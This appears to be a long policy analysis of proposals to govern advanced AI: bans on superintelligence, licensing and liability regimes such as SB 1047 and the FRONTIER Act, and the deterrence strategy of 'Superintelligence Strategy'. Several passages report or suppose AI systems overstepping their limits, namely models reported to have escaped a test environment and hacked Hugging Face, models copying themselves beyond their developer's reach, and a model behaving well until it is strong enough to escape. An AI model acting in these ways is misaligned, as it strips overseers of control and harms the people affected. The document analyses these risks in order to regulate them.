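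The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 in 2026 to ban superintelligence. On 19 November the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto the ban. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she could not tell how the city would identify a violation, what authority it had or what enforcement would require, and she worried that it might have to monitor private digital activity. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city could not currently enforce it but hoped it would prompt other cities to act.

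Under ControlAI's definition, a superintelligent system can defeat the police, among others. If officials wait until somebody has built one, even a national government may be unable to switch it off, and a prosecution would do little good. The law has to take effect earlier, while inspectors can still stop the project. The draft therefore includes rules on precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

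A precursor resource is something developers need and officials can measure, and compute is the only one the draft names. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, which would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Suppliers would also have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law. The 2023 plan would have capped the compute used to train a model, but the draft would only require suppliers to track its use.

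The precursor skills are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. An AI legally counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes, including filtering the training data, making sure training does not reward these behaviours, and watching for other abilities that might carry over to them. Anyone who deliberately tried to materially improve one of the skills would be guilty of helping to develop superintelligence.

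An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. The draft lists only one, automated AI research. Intentionally pursuing it would be a crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence, if the AI acts with "material autonomy".

Suppose a company in Manchester trains a general-purpose model to be better at programming, and testers then find that it can break into corporate networks unaided. A court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence, but would still have to decide whether it had ignored the risk or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Skipping the compulsory filtering would normally be enough to convict the company. If it had taken the precautions and reported the result itself, a scheme that the Home Secretary would have to set up might protect it from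 prosecution.

Inspectors could also test the model without letting the company watch or keep the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests. The Home Secretary could order the company to stop using the model for up to six months at a time, even if nobody had broken the law.

Britain already treats the ingredients of home-made bombs similarly, and shops must report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals. That works because chemists know which ingredients make a bomb. Nobody has made a superintelligence, so ControlAI's list relies on a prediction of how somebody might. The current list might miss the decisive step if it turned out to be, for example, an improvement in long-term planning. The Home Secretary could add skills and accelerants to the list with Parliament's approval, but only after somebody had noticed the gap.

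The draft includes some protection against a list that is too broad. Before prescribing any precautions, the Home Secretary would have to publish the threats they address and evidence that they go no further than those threats require. The government would have to review this assessment at least every six months, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk.

That still leaves open how much general AI would remain legal. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article for the British radio station LBC, Miotti insisted that the ban is not about AI in general. That is clearly true of a program that reads X-rays, but it may not be true of the next general-purpose model, because programming ability helps with hacking and skill in conversation helps with manipulation. The text would let the Home Secretary decide how narrow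 the ban is. A strict one could treat almost every better model as an improvement in a precursor skill, which within Britain would come close to MIRI's halt. A lenient one could prescribe light precautions and let developers continue much as they do now.

### Two ways to define superintelligence

Drafters have tried two main ways of defining superintelligence. The Bloomington ordinance used cognitive performance, covering technology that vastly outperforms any human on measures of intelligence and improves itself. ControlAI's British draft and MIRI's agreement define it by outcome, but MIRI's sets a far higher bar, the ability to destroy humanity.

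The bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress that September combines the two. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the second category as AI capable of threatening or displacing the federal government, which is a lower threshold.

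A performance test is easier to explain, and researchers can compare an AI with people on the same tasks. But computers have played chess better than any human for decades and are not considered superintelligent, so a court would have to decide which fields count and how many make up "most" of them. An outcome test avoids this problem and is based directly on the harm, but it is very hard to apply because nobody can safely run a direct test of whether a system could defeat the army.

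Whether a system is legal also depends on circumstances outside it. A model on an isolated computer might be unable to harm the police, but the same model might succeed if it had internet access and a thousand copies of itself. An illegal system could become legal if the government improved its defences.

The choice of definition matters for a system that automates most AI research but obeys its operators. Because AI research is only one field, the system would probably be legal under Bloomington's test and the performance half of the American bill, although that bill also restricts systems that could help to create superintelligence. Obedience is irrelevant under the British definition, which covers an obedient system that could disable the police if told to, but not a system that can only design neural networks.

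The case would then depend on the British rule on accelerants. Under that rule, AI research has material autonomy if the system decides or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. An operator who told the system to produce a better model and left it to work would break the law, even if the system followed the instruction faithfully. If an engineer approved each plan in advance, the same system could lawfully do nearly all the work. The rule is apparently meant to keep research from running ahead of human understanding, since approval at each stage slows the research down.

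For skills such as hacking, the draft does not count human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". It has no such wording for the approval of research, and it does not define a material stage. A manager who signed 300 experimental plans a day without reading them might therefore keep a project legal. Prosecutors could still argue that the company had been reckless, but adding the missing words would be simpler.

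A narrow system that is superhuman at hacking would not meet a performance test, since it might be unable to do other tasks, such as writing a letter. It could still be superintelligent under the British definition if it were able to cripple police communications or the intelligence services' networks badly enough to damage national security. The draft doesn't make clear whether a system has to be able to defeat one of the four authorities or all of them, which leaves lawyers plenty to dispute. Even if the system fell short of the definition, its hacking would be a precursor skill as soon as the system could hack without human direction.

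| Test | Automates most AI research, obeys its operators | Superhuman at hacking and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomington ordinance | Legal, unless its abilities extend far beyond AI research | Legal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably not superintelligence, but possibly restricted as a system that could help create it | Superintelligence only if hacking alone could disempower humanity or, in the other account, threaten the federal government |
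| British draft, definition | Superintelligence only if it could also defeat the authorities | Superintelligence if it could cripple them badly enough |
| British draft, precursors | Illegal unless a person approves each material stage | Precautions compulsory if it hacks independently; deliberate improvement is a crime |

The second case is close to what AI companies have already built. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a legal commentary on the bill, reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Under the draft, a developer that deliberately made such a model better at autonomous hacking could be prosecuted for helping to develop superintelligence, even though few people would call those models more intelligent than all of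 humanity combined. A security company that did the same to find weaknesses before criminals did could also be prosecuted, because good intentions are no defence.

Such a broad definition is defensible, because if a machine can shut down the state's defences, its other abilities matter little to the public. But it makes the bill a law against AI that threatens national security, and the word "superintelligence" makes the bill sound more distant and more limited than it is. Its supporters in Parliament should know that it would probably affect the companies' current work.

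### From a world laboratory to a coalition

Miotti's plans have always included international measures, but these have changed. Under the 2023 plan, MAGIC would set the compute limits, certify national regulators, respond to emergencies and do the world's AGI research. *A Narrow Path* kept the idea of international institutions, and the summary announcing it called for a response that was "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed".

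In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June, Miotti (2026) proposed that the United States ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international agreement whose members would verify compliance themselves. They would use chip tracking and satellite images, as in MIRI's draft agreement. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

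In his article for LBC, Miotti argued that the United States should begin with bilateral agreements, backed by "credible deterrence" and by the West's control of the chip supply. He described a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, rather than "a global regulator."

Miotti still wants a worldwide prohibition and still thinks one country should go first, as the 2023 paper proposed. He no longer proposes the international regulator or the laboratory, which was the one place where he had expected people to build advanced AI safely. MIRI had likewise moved towards national verification by November 2025. Miotti did not explain the change, but in June he had noted that there was little interest in Washington in international cooperation, and a coalition would probably win support there more easily than a world regulator.

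He published both articles under his own name as ControlAI's chief executive. The British draft is less definite. It requires the government to seek an agreement with "verification, inspection and enforcement arrangements" but doesn't name who would run them. Either an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or a group of allies that share intelligence would fit that description.

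In June Miotti warned that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips might make monitoring impossible within a few years. If he is right, the West's hold on the chip supply would give the coalition power only temporarily, and it would then need the willing cooperation of countries such as China. A treaty with a permanent institution would take longer to negotiate, but unlike a Western coalition, it would give China a part in running the system.

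Miotti wrote in September that ControlAI had spent the previous months sharing its draft US bill with congressional offices in both parties. He said the bill would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development for defence and economic competitiveness continue. He thought pacing, by contrast, would do nothing to reduce the danger of extinction because companies would still reach superintelligence, only later. The separate Sanders–Casar bill would go further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written its rules.

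### The government's objection

British ministers had avoided promising a law of this kind long before Sobel introduced his. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, accepted in a written reply that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two months later, Lord Leong told the House of Lords that existing regulators would enforce the government's principles for safe AI and that ministers would legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). In July a minister told the Lords about a planned bill on regulation for growth and praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

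On the day the bill was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government's position was that the bill was not the right approach.

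That offers little argument for its conclusion. The earlier statements suggest that ministers worry about innovation and prefer to use existing regulators. The Cabinet Office was more explicit about a different proposal, a set of Lords amendments that would have let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. According to Mondaq, it replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. The second point also applies to a British ban on superintelligence, though the Cabinet Office was not talking about Sobel's bill.

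ControlAI does not seem to have published a direct reply. Miotti's LBC article, published about a week after the introduction, doesn't mention the government's position but addresses some of these concerns. On innovation, he writes that AI is vital for defence, science and the economy and that the ban would not affect it. He also presents a domestic ban as the beginning of an international one, which addresses the worry about other countries. Sobel has likewise argued that Britain should use its 2027 G20 presidency to put AI safety on the agenda.

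Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, responded more directly to the argument that the AI Security Institute already protects the country. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest article for the defence think tank RUSI, he pointed out that the institute only does research and tests models that companies choose to submit. It has no power to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, in Britain or abroad. He too wanted Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states.

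Browne makes a good argument against relying on voluntary testing, but it does not show that a ban is the right replacement. The government says it is exploring narrower measures, which might include compulsory precautions against dangerous hacking abilities or a register of large users of compute. ControlAI's draft contains both. Adopting them would give ministers much of the draft's monitoring system without requiring them to define superintelligence or threaten anybody with life imprisonment. It would not give them the ban or the legal duty to seek one worldwide.

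Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Parliament scheduled its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November 2026. Such bills usually come far down the list for a Friday sitting, and once time runs out, a single MP's objection is enough to stop a bill from going further that day. The press seems to have reported no debate or vote on 13 November, so it is unclear whether MPs discussed the bill. Out-Law had already noted that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

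## Licensing and legal liability for AI developers

ControlAI's British bill would let a company start training an AI model without prior approval if it took the prescribed precautions. The group has also proposed a stricter system that would require the largest developers to get a licence before they began training.

Governments faced the choice between liability and licensing long before AI. In 1928 the St Francis Dam in California burst and killed more than 400 people. Los Angeles, which had built the dam, paid compensation, which is how liability law is meant to work. The next year the state introduced a form of licensing, requiring its own engineers to approve any large dam before it was built. A third kind of law would only require dam owners to publish their inspection reports. That would help people living nearby, but an owner could comply by reporting a dangerous crack without repairing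 it.

American states have mostly chosen the third kind of law for AI. New York's legislators wrote that they intended the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to increase transparency. California's SB 53, from 2025, makes large developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own plan but not for having a weak one.

### ControlAI's three licences

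ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposed three licences when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025.

A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's agreement. The developer would have to present detailed plans for managing the model's risks in its intended use, including how to shut the model down. Cloud companies and data centres with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100s, would need a compute licence and have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence.

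A start-up that adapted a licensed model to summarize medical records would declare that purpose. Approval would be automatic if similar products already had licences, although health regulators could still object. If the start-up trained the model further and made it much more capable, it would need a new review.

The American AI Safety Institute, then a small office in the Commerce Department, would become an independent regulator with the power to refuse licences. The President would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with the two parties roughly balanced. Fees from the companies could pay for the regulator. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a model's shutdown. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the British version, proposes the same licences and thresholds but keeps the regulator under a government department.

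*A Narrow Path* lists four conditions that would make a system illegal whatever licence its developer held. Developers could build an "unbounded" system only if they made a robust safety case for it. The regulator could also forbid an AI to use outside networks, even with their owners' permission, if the regulator thought the access too broad. That rule could affect any AI agent that books flights or answers email.

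ControlAI did not explain how the regulator would judge a plan, how quickly it must decide or whether a rejected company could appeal. The administration did not take up the idea. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and left it in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that comprehensive licensing would probably need substantial new legislation, so a later President could not easily impose such a system by order. ControlAI's campaign plan still lists licensing among its policies.

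### California's SB 1047

The CAIS Action Fund's best-known attempt at legislation, California's SB 1047, relied on duties and liability instead. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Action Fund co-sponsored it. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and often helps write it.

The final version of the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. Before training, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological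 or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included comparable harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. This protected companies that publish their models' weights, since they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. It also meant that the duty would not apply to a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in 2026, has the same limit. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would require large providers to be able to cut off a model on request or in a crisis, but would exempt models with public weights.

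Early versions of SB 1047 were closer to licensing, because they would have created a state agency for frontier models and made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In August 2024 legislators removed both provisions, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. They also replaced the requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and limited the main fines to violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat. The state attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would consider how good its protocol was and whether the company had followed it.

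Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a small specialized model might do great harm while a large one does harmless work. That is a fair criticism of the bill's computing threshold, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger difference between the two bills is that SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the liability for critical harms.

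### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July. It would apply many of the state disclosure laws' requirements nationally and add emergency powers and outside assessment.

Its duties grow with the size of the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on it at release and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register. The strictest duties would begin at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended company-based triggers like these, arguing that regulators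 should focus more on the company as a whole and less on individual models.

As with a licence, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering. But registering only requires the company to file a form naming its owners and contacts and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it on safety grounds. The bill's licences go instead to independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess the largest developers at least every six months and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer would have to respond to their recommendations within 14 days, but the bill does not require it to follow them.

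If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that the government would learn about problems it could not act on. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies would have to report, such as the theft of a model's weights, need not have harmed anyone, but the government could intervene only against a very large danger. A company with a poor safety record could keep operating if there were no imminent catastrophic risk.

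The bill creates no new liability for developers and leaves ordinary injury claims to state law, but it protects verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work. A verifier could still lose its licence if the models it approved proved unsafe, but that would not compensate the victims.

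Developers would also gain protection from new state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the pre-emption clause in the package's June draft would expire after three years. The July clause covers fewer subjects but has no end date. A state could probably still pass SB 1047's shutdown duty and liability for critical harms, but not its compulsory audits. It probably could not adopt ControlAI's licences, because the clause mentions requirements that a developer obtain "approval" before training or releasing a model.

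The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That is a reasonable aim, but the bill would restrict the states as soon as it became law, while its safety frameworks would become compulsory at least a year later. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wants the state laws to stay until the federal ones are ready. thezvi worries that an uninterested Commerce official could leave the system unenforced. The bill partly addresses his worry by letting state attorneys general sue, but they would first have to opt in through rules that the same official writes.

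The CAIS Action Fund does not seem to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act or on pre-emption. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Encode, which also co-sponsored SB 1047, calling the FRONTIER Act a step in the right direction with important issues left to fix. The collection does not include the Action Fund, but that is not evidence that the group opposes the bill. The Action Fund also did not co-sponsor SB 53. Instead, it joined a Senate-led coalition that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, as its *Joining the ASAP Coalition* announced.

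Apart from its chip policies, the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* asks for safeguards against malicious use, know-your-customer reporting by providers of advanced models, and protection for whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act falls short on whistleblower protection. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. An employee could confidentially report a safety incident, as any member of the public could, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her. None of the Action Fund's listed priorities would make developers liable for harm, so SB 1047 is evidence of what the group wanted in 2024 but only weak evidence of what it wants now.

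| Part | ControlAI's licences (2025) | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | No large training run, data centre or AI product without a licence; some capabilities banned | No training without a protocol and shutdown ability; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No large developer without registration and a safety framework; outside assessment of the largest |
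| Trigger | 10²⁵ FLOP for training; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for data centres | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | 10²⁶ FLOP, then the company's revenue and spending |
| Place | United States, with a British version | Companies doing business in California | United States |
| Enforcer | An independent commission | The state attorney general, through the courts | The Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general |
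| Exit condition | None | None | None for the duties; emergency orders lapse unless renewed |

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte told a conference in September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Another member of Congress said at the conference that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. Licensing does not have comparable support from both groups.

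### The case for liability

Liability protects the public if investigators can trace a harm to the developer, the developer can pay for it, and the prospect of paying makes the developer more careful.

Suppose criminals use a commercial model to write software that locks a hospital chain's computers and causes $2 billion of damage. The developer's logs might show what the model contributed, but there might be no logs if the criminals downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines. Even with logs, the hospitals would have to persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime, and courts usually do that only if the developer should have foreseen the crime. SB 1047 would have helped the hospitals by covering harms that a model "materially enabled".

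The largest AI companies could afford to pay $2 billion, but a firm that had only just entered the FRONTIER Act's middle tier could not, since it might have earned little more than $50 million in three years. Fines alone would not have deterred much under SB 1047 either. The maximum for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or $10 million for a $100 million run, while critical harms began at $500 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which would have been the main threat.

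Paying damages would probably change the developer's conduct, because criminals often attack hospitals. A company that lost one such case would have good reason to monitor its users more closely before the next attack, and its competitors would notice. Liability therefore works reasonably well for these attacks, except when the developer is small or has released the weights.

It works much worse if a model escapes its developer's control for good. Tracing it might be easy, since few companies could have built it, but the courts might no longer function. Even if they did, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *D* the damage and *A* the company's assets. When *D* is larger than *A*,

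expected damage = *p* × *D*, but expected payment = *p* × *A*

With a 1 per cent chance of $100 trillion in damage, roughly a year of the world's output, the expected damage is $1 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most that amount, so its expected liability is no more than $10 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. Its executives would also suffer in the disaster, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than any lawsuit does. If they go ahead anyway, they probably think the risk is tiny, and liability does not correct that mistake.

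Supporters of liability point out that SB 1047 imposed duties that applied before any harm, and that a court could have ordered a company to stop breaking them. That helps with both cases, but the attorney general would have to discover the violation first, and the court would have to decide what a careful developer does, in effect acting as a safety regulator without a technical staff.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases if the same carelessness could have led to a catastrophe too big to compensate. A developer whose model broke out of a test and damaged one company would pay partly for what might have happened. Developers would therefore face the threat of these damages before a catastrophe, provided that small accidents come first and have similar causes. If a model behaved well until it was strong enough to escape,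 courts would have no smaller case in which to award them.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available for compensation, and insurers could demand precautions before selling a policy. American nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of cover for each site and share a pool of roughly $16 billion. The law that set up this system also caps the operators' liability, and they need licences too. Insurers could price the risk of hacking fairly well because they have paid many claims for it. They have no claims history for a permanent loss of control of AI, and no insurer could pay for one.

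### The case for licensing

Licensing has one clear advantage in addressing the risk of losing control of AI, because a regulator can refuse a licence before anything goes wrong. This works only if officials can recognize a dangerous project and its developer cannot escape their authority.

Officials deciding on a licence before training would have to judge a plan for a model whose abilities nobody can yet predict. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a licence that a developer obtains before training and keeps only by meeting further requirements during training and deployment. Regulators could then stop a run if early tests looked bad, but they would still need to know which results were safe. If they did not, a cautious regulator would refuse every model above some level of ability, and licensing would become a halt for the most advanced systems. ControlAI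 would accept that for superintelligence, but a government that adopted licensing as a compromise might not expect it.

Licensing would do less about the hospital attack, because criminals don't apply for application licences and could use a foreign model or one trained below the threshold. Koonin, in a paper on the limits of AI regulation, argues that no single jurisdiction can constrain what AI can do, because the knowledge is public and many countries develop it. ControlAI's proposed solution was an international deal in which Britain, France, China and others would accept American safety standards. Without one, the customer checks at data centres are probably the most useful part of its system against criminals, because they could help the police trace an attacker who had rented chips.

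Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls the idea impractical and anti-competitive, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those asking for it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, admitted no new major carrier between 1938 and 1978. Under ControlAI's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, most start-ups would not need a training licence, but a university with a few hundred chips would need a compute licence and could afford the paperwork less easily than a large company.

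The fees are a more serious weakness. ControlAI cites the Food and Drug Administration, which gets nearly half its budget from the industries it regulates. But the FDA expects to approve many drugs, whereas an AI regulator might have to refuse every application from the companies that provide most of its income. Congress could remove that conflict of interest by funding the regulator directly. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would face similar pressure because each developer would choose its own verifier. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and orders an annual report to Congress on whether they are.

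Officials could also refuse a licence for bad reasons, for instance because the company's founder had criticized the President. Balancing the commission's membership between the parties would make that harder, but the President would choose the chairman, and without a deadline the commission could leave an application unanswered. The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and get a decision within 30 days of applying. It could challenge a final order in court, but would generally have to wait to challenge a provisional one.

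Companies can face sudden government orders even without a licensing law. According to thezvi, the government had already used export controls to temporarily shut down Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only legal way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, though officials could try to avoid it by citing a different reason.

Under a licensing system, a project stops if officials do nothing, while under the FRONTIER Act it continues. For a product that summarizes medical records, delay is a real loss, and a court can usually remedy the harm from a mistake. But mistakenly approving an AI that could escape permanently can't be undone. ControlAI's proposal partly accounts for this difference by automatically approving familiar products, though it would still require a licence for every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, including many that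 pose no such danger.

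## Deterrence, nonproliferation and competition between states

Licensing, liability and MIRI's halt all depend on governments being willing to restrain their own companies. Dan Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS, doubts that great powers will give up a technology with so much military value and would rather have them restrain each other. In March 2025 he published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

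*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states pursue deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. To deter rivals from trying to dominate the world through AI, states would threaten to sabotage any such attempt. To prevent proliferation, they would keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. To stay competitive, each would strengthen its own economy and armed forces with AI, above all by making its own chips.

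The three men signed the paper as individuals, but CAIS's lobbying arm also supports the strategy. In the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its director, Varun Krovi, attributed the strategy to the Center and urged policymakers to put it into action. Hendrycks also advised Scale AI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the ChinaTalk podcast *Superintelligence Strategy with Dan Hendrycks*. At least two of the three men therefore had ties to companies that the strategy would affect.

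### The alternatives they reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly", meaning so much power that nuclear weapons no longer protect its rivals. AI might locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile defence that stops any retaliation. They think a state would most likely gain such a monopoly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They give the example of an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. Together, 10,000 copies of it would do the work of a million researchers. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

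Rivals would have reason to fear such a project because the developer could use the AI to dominate them, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

The paper's case against leaving AI unregulated is based on the risk of terrorism. It argues that wide access to AI would help attackers more than defenders, because an engineered virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and power stations often run software with known flaws for years.

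*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary moratorium fails because the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, are the ones that armies want. It adds that without verification, each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and without a threat of force, some would break their promises. This is a good argument against a promise to pause if a safety test gives an alarming result. It is much weaker against MIRI's proposed agreement, which appeared eight months later and includes inspections, chip tracking and "protective actions" against violators. Only the point about what armies want applies equally to both.

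Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a bid for monopoly on advanced AI. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested a Manhattan Project for the technology. They picture a compound in the American desert, easily visible to Chinese satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese citizens. They expect that China would act before the project succeeded and that the result would be extreme escalation, with human extinction as the worst foreseeable outcome. An international laboratory like the one Miotti proposed in 2023 would avoid much of this problem. They dismiss that idea mainly because policymakers have shown less interest in it, which is little evidence of whether it would work.

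### How mutual sabotage would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper claims that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, whether or not their governments recognize it.

A state would begin by finding out what its rivals were building. Satellites can spot large data centres, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that at most AI companies a spy needs only a flaw unknown to the maker in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. The state would act if it judged a project "destabilizing" because the project might give the rival a monopoly or escape the rival's control. The clearest example is an intelligence recursion. The state could then choose from a range of increasingly severe measures.

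| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; quietly spoiling training runs; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats to targets unrelated to AI |

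If American spies learned that a Chinese company was about to hand its research over to thousands of AI agents, American hackers might first corrupt some of the training data. The company would get a disappointing model and might blame its own engineers, since training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. If it carried on, an attack that shut down the cooling system would show Beijing that another state objected. Missiles would be a late resort, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states would probably never need them.

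They expect governments to hold back because it is not worth starting a project that a rival will wreck. Protecting such a project would be very hard. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and adding more chips later would be extremely difficult. A rival could still recruit an insider, sabotage the site during construction or threaten a different target.

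Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Adam Khoja, a CAIS researcher, worked closely on the original MAIM paper.

The strategy includes several ways to keep the standoff stable. Rivals would discuss the escalation ladder in advance so that neither mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and would build them far from cities. They could also allow inspections, perhaps by an AI that examined a rival's code and reported only whether the code broke the rules.

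In an appendix, *Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks and says it is describing a situation that already exists. That is a fair defence of its forecast, but the paper also recommends that states develop more cyberweapons against AI projects.

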